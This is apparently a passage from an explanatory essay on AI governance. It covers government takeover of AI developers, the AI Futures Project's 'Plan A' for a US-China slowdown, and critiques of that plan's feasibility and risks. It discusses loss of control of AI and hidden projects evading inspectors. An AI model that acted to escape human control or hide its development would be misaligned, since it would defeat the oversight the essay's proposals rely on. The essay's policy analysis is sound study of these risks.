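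An executive order from the same month calls for a voluntary arrangement that lets the government examine top models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, nearly half of a six-week window. An order to withdraw a model from customers would not necessarily stop its developer from using it internally, where a leader might do its most important work. But the case shows that the government can act quickly against a leading developer under existing law.

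The government could go further and take over the AI companies. A reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a proposal for slowing AI development, asks why the government would not simply do this. He thinks the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, provides the legal authority, and that taking over unpopular companies could win votes. He doubts that any government that believed superintelligence was near would leave it in private hands.

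A government takeover would give the leader an army and legal authority, but the government would still need people who understood the AI. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive and backs down after employees protest. Employees would lose much of this influence once AI did their work. A small group of officials and executives might then be able to act quickly, with few people in a position to stop them.

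### Slowing down and sharing the lead

The AI Futures Project recommends preventing the sharp phase. Its Plan A would limit how fast developers could improve their best AI. In the project's scenario, the plan delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports, but they think the world could use a delay to prepare.

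Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal. The United States and China would regulate the most advanced AI together, so that each could take time over safety without fearing that the other would race ahead. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* sets out the main steps:

1. The United States and China declare their AI computing power, and the whole world pauses the training of new models.
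2. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules. Leading companies have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.
3. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could easily seize them. China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each is expected to destroy its own chips before the other can take them.
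4. Once people are certain that AI is safe, they hand control over to it.

Kokotajlo's plan would shrink any window for decisive action in two ways. A follower could use the leader's discoveries as soon as they were published, which would remove much of the leader's head start. The plan would also ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. He thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues.

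Companies would keep their models' weights secret, because a hidden project could otherwise use them to start its own intelligence explosion. On the default path, superintelligence comes two months after AI that outperforms top human experts. A hidden project would probably be slower. With 5% of the leading developer's chips, it would take about a year to make the same progress under Davidson and Houlden's middle values, which would give inspectors more time to find the project.

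The AI Futures Project prefers Plan A to Plan S, a complete stop, because treaties don't last forever. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after about thirty years. It thinks even a well-run stop could collapse within a decade and start another dangerous race. A longer stop would also give hidden projects more time. But the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S, and says it would be the better choice if the deal were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety.

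*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan doesn't explain how countries would make decisions together, only how they would monitor and destroy chips. Two governments could see the same research and disagree about whether it was too dangerous to continue. During a slow phase they might have months to argue, but if one thought the other was about to break the deal, they might have only days.

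In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson objects that a failed deal could leave the world in more danger. He compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. If countries held back software but kept building data centres, a later intelligence explosion could be ten times as fast.

That would take about 46 times as many chips, using Davidson and Houlden's middle values. The world would have that many in a little over three years at the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year. Published research might leave rivals almost level when the deal collapsed. But if progress were ten times as fast, a one-week lead would represent as much progress as a ten-week lead at the slower speed.

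Destroying the chips would prevent this if both countries did it. Larsen accepts that building more data centres makes sense only if the inspections and the arrangements for destroying chips are reliable.

The plan may never be adopted. Its authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2% to 8% chance that countries adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade. Friedman argues that the scenario assumes the political change it needs to explain. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list, not a prediction.

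Whoever is ahead would also have to give up the most in a deal. The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it would otherwise fall further behind, and the leading AI companies to oppose one because it would limit their power. In *AI 2027*, China makes its best offer when OpenBrain is three months ahead, and the President sees no reason to accept. American leaders might be more willing to agree earlier, while they were still unsure their country would win.
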